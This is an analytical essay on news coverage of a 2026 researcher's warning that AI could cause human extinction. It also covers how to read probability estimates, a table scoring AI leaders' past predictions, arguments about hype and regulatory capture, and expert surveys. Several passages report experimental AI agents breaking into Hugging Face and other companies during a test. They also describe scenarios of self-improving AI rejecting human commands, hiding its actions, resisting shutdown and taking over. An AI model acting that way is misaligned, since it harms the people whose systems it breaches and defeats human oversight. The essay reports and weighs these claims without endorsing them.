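Several well-known people had given similar warnings before. Lichtenberg lists Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing development. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and reached 169 million by 13 September, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

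Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar gave PBS several reasons why Coxon's warning drew attention. Coxon was leaving the industry after working at two of its top companies, and his warning was very severe. Colleagues then backed him up when they could have kept their distance. AI systems had also recently broken into other companies' computers.

The researcher's departure cannot by itself explain why the warning reached the networks, because Hinton, Leike and Sharma had left too. Support from colleagues was a bigger difference. When a researcher resigns without such support, reporters have only one person's word, which readers can put down to a grievance. Once Hubinger, the head of the relevant team, had replied "Jacob is correct here", reporters could treat the account of what people at Anthropic believed as confirmed. Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views when Gary Marcus reproduced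 it on 10 September, about six times as many as Leike's resignation.

In late July, Democracy Now! reported that OpenAI had admitted that experimental AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a supposedly controlled test. OpenAI then disclosed that several other companies had been hacked. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) thought the incident gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue, which Hinton had not been able to offer in 2023. It was much better evidence that agents can do serious and unexpected damage than that they could end the human race.

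Lichtenberg puts more weight on the politics of data centers. Polls first showed majority opposition to them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was resigning. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before Coxon's posts, 64% of respondents said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People angry about their electricity bills may be readier to believe the worst of the companies responsible, even if the bills give them no particular reason to believe AI could cause extinction.

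Luck probably mattered as well. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. Lichtenberg forgets this when he writes that over 100 million accounts on X showed that the public was ready for the idea. X counts views, which can include several by the same person and some by people who thought the post was nonsense.

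There is only one such success to compare with a handful of earlier attempts, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. Hinton had given his warning on *60 Minutes* three years earlier, which Forlini overlooks in suggesting that Coxon's may have been the first AI warning to break into the mainstream. Coxon's differed in how many programmes covered it within a week.

### What the programmes told viewers

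A viewer who hears that AI might kill everyone needs to know how likely the speaker thinks that is, who made the estimate, and what period it covers. It also helps to hear how it would happen, what an informed critic thinks, and whether anything can be done.

PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a seven-minute interview with Ramkumar, covered much of this on the first day. He attributed the probability, more than 10% within a decade, to one of Anthropic's top scientists. In the scenario he described, AI systems begin to train themselves and grow much more powerful, and some learn to reject human commands. One that can direct drones or robots might then decide that it does not need people to reach its objectives. The anchor, Geoff Bennett, clarified that this did not describe present-day chatbots, and Ramkumar added that the researchers were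 not necessarily calling the outcome likely.

However, the attribution of the estimate changed twice during the interview. Hubinger had written "I personally think" before his figure, but Ramkumar changed this to "we think", as if Anthropic's scientists had agreed on a number. Bennett then attributed it to Coxon and made it "roughly 10 percent". Viewers could easily have concluded that the man who resigned had worked out the odds and that his colleagues had checked them.

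Nobody on the programme disputed the risk. Ramkumar mentioned David Sacks, an adviser to the president, who says that companies like Anthropic make such claims to promote their models and to shape regulation in their favour. Even if he is right about their motives, that would not make the estimate wrong. Ramkumar also said the risks were "becoming undeniable", and Bennett agreed. The break-ins were beyond dispute, but many experts rejected the idea that they were a step towards extinction. Viewers heard about divisions in Congress and a possible agreement with China, but not about anything they could do themselves.

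On *Newsnight*, Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". She replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, uses the exchange to argue that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. Derbyshire could have asked how anyone arrives at such a number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Hinton telling CNN that people who estimate these probabilities are "really just making a wild guess".

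Coxon told Cooper that he was more afraid of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent" than of what the models could already do, according to Zeteo. On Fox News he warned that, unless development slowed, AI that improves itself might be able to take over the world by the end of the decade, and he called for international cooperation. Baier asked whether he had coordinated his resignation with anyone else, and he said no.

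The Daily Wire complains that Coxon never explained how AI would get from hacking a website to destroying humanity. That complaint is fair, and Marcus, who agrees with The Daily Wire on little else about this subject, made it too. The Daily Wire also argues that most critical infrastructure is physically separated from the internet, but the Stuxnet worm reached equipment in an Iranian nuclear facility that was separated in this way, probably on a USB drive.

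The missing steps would not have taken long to explain. Axios' short written guide describes two main routes to catastrophe: people could use powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. It lists what systems would need to do much better before the second could happen, including planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

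Bonilla's article on NewsBusters, a conservative media monitor, is the only side-by-side account of the evening newscasts of 14 September. NewsBusters' parent organisation, the Media Research Center, exists to combat what it regards as falsehoods and censorship by the news media. Bonilla thought journalists were campaigning for rules that would favour the big AI companies. He criticised ABC and NBC and praised CBS for their tone, which doesn't show whether any of them gave the figure, its source and period, the steps, a dissenting expert or any advice.

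CBS's *Sunday Morning* had almost three weeks to prepare its 27 September report, *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (CBS News, 2026). The correspondent David Pogue began with AI "going rogue" that summer in an unmarked San Francisco building, so viewers started with an event rather than a prediction. He then spoke to Daniel Kokotajlo, Hinton and Alex Turner about the danger of AI teaching itself to become smarter. For another view, he asked Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI program, whether people should take the recent warnings seriously.

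Ng was a good choice because he has built large AI systems and could challenge the forecast on technical grounds, which is more useful to viewers than a politician calling it a hoax. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Surveys of researchers have produced conflicting results, so it is unclear whether three worried guests and one sceptic reflect opinion in the field. The CBS News summary of the segment includes neither a probability nor advice for viewers.

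### How to read "more than 10%"

Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" describes how strongly he believes that AI will kill everyone within ten years. He thinks this is more likely than drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten on the first try. The figure is only a lower limit, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%.

He cannot have based the figure on past cases, because there are none of a species building superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares his warning to a hypothetical announcement by Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys how large a 10% risk of death is, and why people outside the AI companies were appalled. But Boeing's safety staff can draw on records of millions of flights, while inside an AI lab, Axios explains, the same number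 can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Hubinger's 10% figure is about systems that did not exist in September 2026. In a follow-up post quoted by The Daily Wire, he wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. A programme that showed the figure over footage of someone using a chatbot would give the wrong impression of both the figure and the chatbot.

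Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, about four years away, and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave one for the next ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk would be about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't expect an even spread, since he thinks the danger depends on when superintelligence arrives. Still, attaching his number to Coxon's deadline makes the claim considerably stronger than either man made it.

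Reporters also mix up the events that such numbers refer to. Axios gave Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. In the interview quoted by Fortune, Hinton said it was the chance "that these things will take over", which some or all people might survive. He also said that almost all experts would agree that the true figure was very likely between 1% and 99%. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, and he may still have overstated the agreement, since Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

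An overall estimate is easier to question if the speaker breaks it into steps. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 40% chance that everyone dies as a result:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, or 10%

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show where people disagree. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, mainly disputes the last step. He expects superintelligence eventually, though not soon, but says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would wipe out the entire species. Someone who accepted the first two numbers but lowered the third to 2% would get 0.5%.

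Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned, is confident about the middle step. He expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, but said only that most people "could die" if that happened. Interviewers would learn more by asking each guest which step they doubt most than by asking only for an overall estimate.

Hubinger's figure is a guess, but his alarm is a reason to look into the matter, because he studies how to control AI systems for a living and has seen work that outsiders have not. His expertise is less useful for predicting how governments and armies would respond to a dangerous system, which also affects whether people would survive.

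A news anchor could say most of this in about 15 seconds: "A senior researcher at Anthropic puts the chance at more than one in ten over the next ten years. That is his personal judgement about future systems. Nobody can measure the chance, and some experts think his estimate is far too high."

### Whether the warning was too vague

Forlini worried that Coxon would create more anxiety than change. Coxon had not pointed to a project that regulators could stop or described an occasion when managers ignored a danger, and he had published no emails or screenshots. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and expected this to lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. By that standard, the broadcaster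 Megyn Kelly's website was wrong to call him a whistleblower in the headline *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026).

The lack of detail matters most for Coxon's statement that neither company "is acting responsibly", because examples would have helped people judge that accusation about the companies' conduct. It matters less for his claim about what AI researchers believe, which his colleagues could confirm without documents. Marcus accepts Coxon as a witness to how people at the two companies think but not as an authority on humanity's fate, and he complains that the media rarely make this distinction.

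Coxon's defenders can reply that he was not trying to expose a particular offence. Ramkumar told PBS that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and concluded within months that no company could develop AI safely, given competition between companies and the race with China. If Coxon is right, catching one reckless manager would change little. But competitive pressure affects particular decisions, such as how long to test a model before releasing it, and describing even one of them would have given viewers something to judge.

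Coxon's posts mentioned a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities as one of the costly measures that might be necessary to prevent a global race. That is a definite proposal, though only governments could carry it out, so Forlini is too harsh in writing that Coxon did not say what should be done. Coxon appealed directly to other researchers, asking them to consider pressing for different conditions. Others on social media suggested that ordinary people call their legislators.

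Forlini gives him credit for surrendering his Anthropic shares just before the company was due to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Even people who suspect AI companies of using such warnings as marketing would struggle to argue that he was trying to raise the value of his own Anthropic stock. The Daily Wire objects that he may still own shares in OpenAI. If he owned none, it would be more likely that he believed what he said, but he could still be wrong about the future.

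## How company leaders' claims have turned out and what motives are alleged

Nobody can check Coxon's end-of-decade warning yet, but the deadlines for many older claims about AI have passed. In 1960, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade, as the historian Thomas Haigh recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. Haigh is a sceptic, and two of his statements appear in the table below.

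For every claim, the table gives the speaker's words, the date, any deadline, what had happened by early December 2026, and whether outsiders could have found good evidence for the claim on the day it was made. Any prediction that came true late counts as a miss.

| Who and when | Words | Deadline | Outcome | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now"; deep learning would do better "within five years" | 2021, though he allowed that it might take ten years | Missed. Hospitals still want more radiologists | Some, for reading certain kinds of image |
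| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla sold its first robotaxi rides in June 2025 | None |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on | Never | Wrong by spring 2023 | Weak |
| Haigh, about the end of 2024 | Writing one word at a time works against producing "new ideas and insights" | None | Overtaken by the proofs of 2026 | Some |
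| Haigh, same column | Truly autonomous cars "remain elusive despite massive investment" | None, a claim about the present | Already doubtful when he wrote it | Mixed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In "three to six months", AI would be "writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed in general. Anthropic reported that share for its own code a year later | Some, but not for so short a period |
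| Demis Hassabis, April 2025 | The end of disease, "maybe within the next decade or so" | About 2035 | Open | Very little |
| Musk, April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | End of 2026 | All but certain to miss | None |
| Kevin Weil of OpenAI, October 2025 | GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems | None, a claim about the present | False. The answers were already in print | None |

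### Self-driving cars

Musk told investors about the million robotaxis at a Tesla event. Tesla began selling rides in Austin more than four years after his deadline, with about ten cars and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each. On 4 December 2026 the Texas register listed 1,958 Tesla robotaxis, about 0.2% of a million, and some of those may not have been carrying passengers. But Musk was right that cars could learn to drive themselves. Tesla now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in parts of eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, and its rival Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

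Hudson Labs (2026), which makes research tools for investors, listed and scored 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla, including the successes. Of the 47 it lists from February 2019 to January 2022, eight came true on time, 36 did not, and three were impossible to score or not yet due. The scoring is strict, and it counts a miss for 2020, when Musk said Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries and it delivered 499,550. He did better with factories, correctly predicting volume production in Shanghai by the end of 2019. Only one of his 11 predictions about self-driving and robotaxis in those three years came true, a prediction that Tesla would release a test version of its software eight days later.

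Outsiders had little reason to believe him even then. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself and claimed in the caption that someone sat behind the wheel only because the law required it. The executive in charge of the Autopilot software later testified that the company had staged the video, according to flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a blog post that cites Reuters. The car followed a route that Tesla had mapped in advance, showed abilities the system lacked, and crashed during filming.

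That executive was Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI work and has taken over some of the forecasting. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 he told shareholders unsupervised driving would reach customers' own cars "somewhere around Q2 next year". In the skipped question, owners of cars with an older computer, known as Hardware 3, asked whether they would get a free upgrade. Tesla has acknowledged that those cars cannot support unsupervised driving. Their computer is newer than the one Tesla was installing in 2016, when it announced that every new car already had the hardware for full self-driving.

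Even an accurate figure can persuade people of more than it should. In July 2026 Elluswamy said that Tesla's robotaxis had driven over 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By one estimate, American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. Ordinary drivers covering Tesla's distance would therefore expect 0.76 crashes, and their chance of having none at all would be:

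e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47, or 47%

A fleet no safer than the average driver would have had nearly an even chance of the same clean record if "notable" meant a crash reported to the police. If it meant a more serious crash, the record would be even less impressive.

The Independent quoted Musk as saying that his predictions have "a pretty good track record". In July 2023, however, he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. Investors sued over his timelines, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, agreeing with Tesla's lawyers that his statements were corporate puffery, a legal term for vague optimism that investors should know to discount. Television viewers are rarely told to discount such statements. Wayt (2025), in *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality*, argued that missed deadlines had become more serious because investors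 had pushed the value of Musk's companies much higher.

### Radiologists, programmers and patients

Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. He had some evidence, because neural networks had recently become much better at recognising images. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result. In 2025 Steve Lohr of *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and that they used AI widely. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

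That defence is partly fair, because software matches specialists at finding certain things in certain scans. But Hinton had also given career advice, and a student who followed it would have stayed out of a profession that was short of staff ten years later.

Amodei's claim about code is the hardest in the table to judge, because he didn't say whose code he meant. Most listeners would have assumed he meant software in general. A few weeks after he spoke, Sundar Pichai put AI's share of the code at Google at well over 30%, and Satya Nadella put it at 20% to 30% at Microsoft. The share was rising quickly, but nothing suggested that the whole industry would reach 90% within six months.

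In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. A year later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That figure deserves more trust than a remark on stage, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors in such a filing. But it is a poor guide to the rest of the industry, because Anthropic makes the tool and has every reason to use it as much as possible. Anthropic's engineers also direct and review the work. Amodei had said in 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, but people tended to leave that out when they repeated his number.

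Hassabis's promise about all disease within ten years runs until about 2035, but one of his nearer forecasts can already be checked. In January 2025 he hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs alongside Google DeepMind, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, but it did not. A delay of a year or so is weak evidence about whether AI will eventually transform medicine, but it matters a good deal for a ten-year promise.

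### The Erdős problems and the proofs that followed

In October 2025 Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as "open" if he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already published one. Hassabis replied that the episode was embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post.

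GPT-5's literature search was useful because it found papers that an expert who maintained the list had missed. But Weil presented it as a mathematical breakthrough, a mistake he would have avoided by asking Bloom before posting.

Within a year of this, AI was producing original mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of the mathematicians whose work had spurred OpenAI on, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found it with Claude at Anthropic (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since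 the 1970s.

### The sceptics' record

LeCun worked for Meta when he made his claim about the table, so not every sceptic is from outside the industry. He argued that no text explains something so obvious, so a system trained on text could not learn it. By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions. His mistake was to reason about what text contains without testing what a model could infer from it. Haigh also quotes his broader view that large language models are "not a path toward human-level intelligence". He gave no date or test for that claim, so it remains open.

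Haigh tested ChatGPT on six variants of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining door. Switching would not help in any of Haigh's variants, including one in which the host opens a door and reveals the car, but ChatGPT recommended it every time.

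The experiment was good evidence about ChatGPT in 2024, and anyone could have repeated it. Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was "just faking it" and that a technology so good at faking intelligence was an "unlikely" basis for the real thing. His argument does not apply to proofs that a computer checks line by line, because those cannot be faked.

Haigh's remark about cars was doubtful for a different reason. Waymo was selling about 150,000 driverless rides a week near the end of 2024. He was right if "truly autonomous" means able to drive anywhere in any weather, but readers could easily have concluded that no company had a working driverless taxi. He named Musk as the main source of broken promises in this field, and he seems to have judged the whole industry by Musk's forecasts.

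Some sceptics make claims that are easy to check. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got its first A within three months. In 2022, Gary Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting mathematicians' ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can verify. AI has since improved greatly on proofs, but the deadline is still three years away.

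Sceptics have done better at predicting how slowly people would adopt a technology. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every New Year since. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would arrive later than the industry promised and would operate under restrictions at first.

Sceptics also exaggerate their opponents' claims. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that two works assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade: the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them people slow down and keep control. The book's claim is conditional, as its title shows, and Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when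 anyone will build such a system.

### Where the claims went wrong

Company leaders were most often wrong about dates, and next most often about how widely people would use a technology. They were much better at predicting what AI would eventually be able to do. Cars now drive themselves and AI writes most of the code at one large company, but later than promised and on a smaller scale. The leaders had usually seen something work in a laboratory or under favorable conditions, and they allowed too little time for rare failures, regulators, old hardware and the parts of a job that nobody had demonstrated. Weil's was the only company claim that was simply false about what a system had done.

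The sceptics in the table made the opposite mistake and underestimated what AI could do. They had seen a system fail and concluded that similar systems would keep failing. This suggests that television viewers who hear a new claim have more reason to doubt the predicted date than the predicted ability, and just as much reason to doubt a claim that AI will never do something.

The table shows how claims can go wrong but not how often they do, because its nine claims are not a random sample. People remember claims that were bold or turned out badly. Hardly anyone would quote a forecaster who had correctly predicted in 2019 that driverless taxis would be operating in several cities by 2026. Several of the nine were included because they make good examples, and two come from Musk, who misses deadlines so often that including him would lower any average.

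It also leaves out claims that nobody knows how to score. Haigh reports that in 2024 Altman expected superhuman general intelligence within four or five years, while Musk expected it within one or two. Musk's deadline has passed, but people still disagree about what would count as superhuman general intelligence. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would be better at mathematics than nearly every human, but it might still be worse than a teenager at many other things.

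### Promises as a way to raise money

The simplest explanation for exaggerated promises is that they attract investors. Haigh argues that faith in ever larger language models drove the investment boom, since few companies could show savings from AI when he wrote. In its introduction to an interview with Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, KQED describes an "AI hype machine" that has sent technology companies' valuations to record heights. The prospect of enormous future profits can justify a share price that current sales cannot, which gives executives a reason to predict that those profits will come sooner.

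This account explains Musk's robotaxi claims well, but it seems to explain poorly why executives warn that their own products might kill everyone, since most businesses try to hide their dangers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the American cigarette makers whose executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, defend themselves by constantly warning the public about risks that might arise in the future.

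### Criti-hype and doom trolling

Critics of the industry say alarm about a technology might help sell it by reinforcing the company's claims. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's extravagant claims about its technology and repeats them as predictions of doom, according to Horning's *The postman always rings twice*. Vinsel's example was social media, where critics who said that targeted advertising controls people's minds were repeating the platforms' sales pitch to advertisers. He also thought that some academics had a financial interest in speculative dangers because they could get funding to study them.

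Vinsel was therefore mainly criticising the critics, but others soon applied his word to the companies. Vice invited him to discuss AI doom on a programme that warned listeners that people who say a technology could ruin us all are often "selling something". Haigh uses the term for the one-sentence 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks the statement helped the industry by reinforcing the idea that AI matters more than anything else. He adds that the warning is persuasive partly because it uses the words "artificial intelligence", since a warning that large language models will kill us all would make people ask "how, exactly?"

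Bender made a related charge in a BBC article quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She called the companies' alarm part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared an earlier round of warnings to a man shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't intend to have, but he told the magazine that most of the people giving them meant well.

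Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, uses the term "doom trolling" for companies' practice of frightening the public with their own products. He told Hari Sreenivasan on Christiane Amanpour's programme in June 2026 (PBS, *Doom Trolling*) that companies do this partly to make the technology seem important, partly to recruit engineers who already think in those terms, and perhaps in the hope of useful regulation. But he thinks the main reason is that people in Silicon Valley have talked this way for so long that it no longer sounds strange to them, and he calls the belief "quasi-religious".

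Newport's position on the dangers also needs evidence. He told Sreenivasan that Anthropic's model Mythos was not a revolutionary advance in finding software weaknesses, but he gave no test results, so viewers had to trust his authority as they would a company's. Within weeks, Democracy Now! reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. That incident involved a different company's system, but fears about AI's threat to computer security were clearly more than publicity.

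Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that if AI companies believe their products may destroy the economy or humanity, they are morally obliged to stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are spreading anxiety to enrich shareholders. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it as long as less cautious carmakers existed.

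Company leaders would deny that these are the only two possibilities. They could believe that AI is dangerous, that someone will build it anyway, and that the world would be safer if they built it first. This reason could be good or merely convenient, depending on whether one company's withdrawal would slow the others down. It might, if it scared investors, or it might only remove the most careful competitor. Newport rejects the idea that the technology is inevitable, and he is right that companies choose which products to build. But his dilemma is about how the companies ought to behave, and the danger they describe could be real even if they are behaving badly.

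### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his view, frightened politicians would pass rules that only large companies could afford to follow, which would hurt start-ups. Sacks also has an interest in the outcome, since venture capitalists invest in start-ups.

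If AI companies support regulation to hold back small competitors, as Sacks alleges, the rules they support should be harder on those competitors than on themselves. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a new agency to license the most powerful AI systems. This fits the allegation, because OpenAI could have paid for lawyers and tests that a newcomer could not. Anthropic, however, supported California's 2025 law, which places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to hold back small competitors would be unlikely to support a law that mostly exempts them, although it might still prefer California's rules to tougher ones.

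The US government also reacted in ways that Anthropic can't have wanted. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls that June to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, after it had spent weeks warning officials about Mythos. Newport told PBS that the company had got what it asked for. If Anthropic had hoped for rules that would slow its rivals, it got restrictions on its own models instead. That doesn't prove its motives were innocent, because plans often go wrong.

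### Evidence that the speakers mean it

AI researchers were telling stories of doom and salvation long before companies had chatbots to sell. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a journal article on how ChatGPT became the subject of hype, says that such stories have come from experts at the centre of the field since the early 1950s, rather than from an uninformed public. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

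Private statements are better evidence than television interviews of whether the alarm is only marketing, because company staff would have less reason to sound afraid when no customer is listening. In the post that PBS News Hour read on air, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". His word isn't proof, but there is also written evidence from Altman. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, he told Musk in an email later disclosed in court that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He appears to have been both afraid of AI and ambitious about it before he had anything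 to sell.

A sacrifice is evidence of a speaker's sincerity if it was made knowingly. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI amid disputes over how much priority to give safety (Fortune, 2026). Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice. Anthropic's co-founders signed July's appeal for ways of pacing AI development but went on building AI. The resignations are strong evidence of what those individuals believe, but much weaker evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe.

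The cynics have a stronger case when leaders' statements are compared over time. Newport points out that executives warned for months that white-collar jobs would disappear, then changed their minds in the spring of 2026, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public. Altman said he was glad to have been wrong about jobs. Amodei, in Newport's paraphrase, said he had meant parts of jobs. Altman had also changed his position on regulation. He asked for licences in 2023, but in 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

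The timing is suspicious, but executives may also have noticed that mass unemployment had not arrived. Newport says the companies then switched to warning about AI improving itself beyond human control, which seems unlikely to calm investors before a share sale. He concludes from the erratic messages that nobody was following a clever plan.

These accounts are compatible. A founder can sincerely fear AI, enjoy the attention that fear brings, and support rules that she thinks are necessary and that would also help her company. Her interests can also shape her beliefs. Someone who has spent ten years and billions of dollars on a technology has a strong motive to believe that it is important and that she is the right person to build it. Private emails would show that she believed this, but not how she came to believe it.

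### What a motive can tell viewers

Knowing that a speaker has something to gain should make viewers give less weight to the speaker's word. It should not make them believe the opposite. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger, which means odds of 1 to 9. An expert with nothing to gain would issue a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that warning should triple the odds:

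1:9 × (0.60 ÷ 0.20) = 3:9, or a 25% chance

Now suppose the speaker profits from alarm and would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not AI is dangerous. The warning is then not evidence either way, so the viewer's estimate should stay at 10%. Lowering it to 5% because the speaker is greedy would be a mistake, since greed is not evidence that AI is safe.

Tobacco companies had an obvious motive for denying that smoking causes cancer, but researchers disproved this denial by comparing smokers with non-smokers. The result would have been the same if the executives had believed what they said. Nobody can yet make such a comparison for a catastrophe caused by future AI, so people argue about motives, partly because that is easier than examining the argument itself.

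OpenAI's reasons to impress investors don't show whether its claims are true. It had the same reasons in October 2025, when Weil announced the Erdős solutions, as in September 2026, when it announced the Navier–Stokes proof. Old papers showed that the Erdős problems had already been solved, but the Navier–Stokes proof held up when people checked the Lean code.

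## What AI experts think and how it is measured

Viewers who can't check a claim, and know that the speaker has something to gain, can still ask whether other experts agree. Since 2023, several organisations have surveyed thousands of AI researchers. A producer could cite these surveys to report either that up to half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or that only 3% name extinction as their main worry.

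### Experts and the public

In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults, weighted to match the population, and 1,013 people working on AI who had written papers for or spoken at one of 21 conferences. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that the experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public.

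| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

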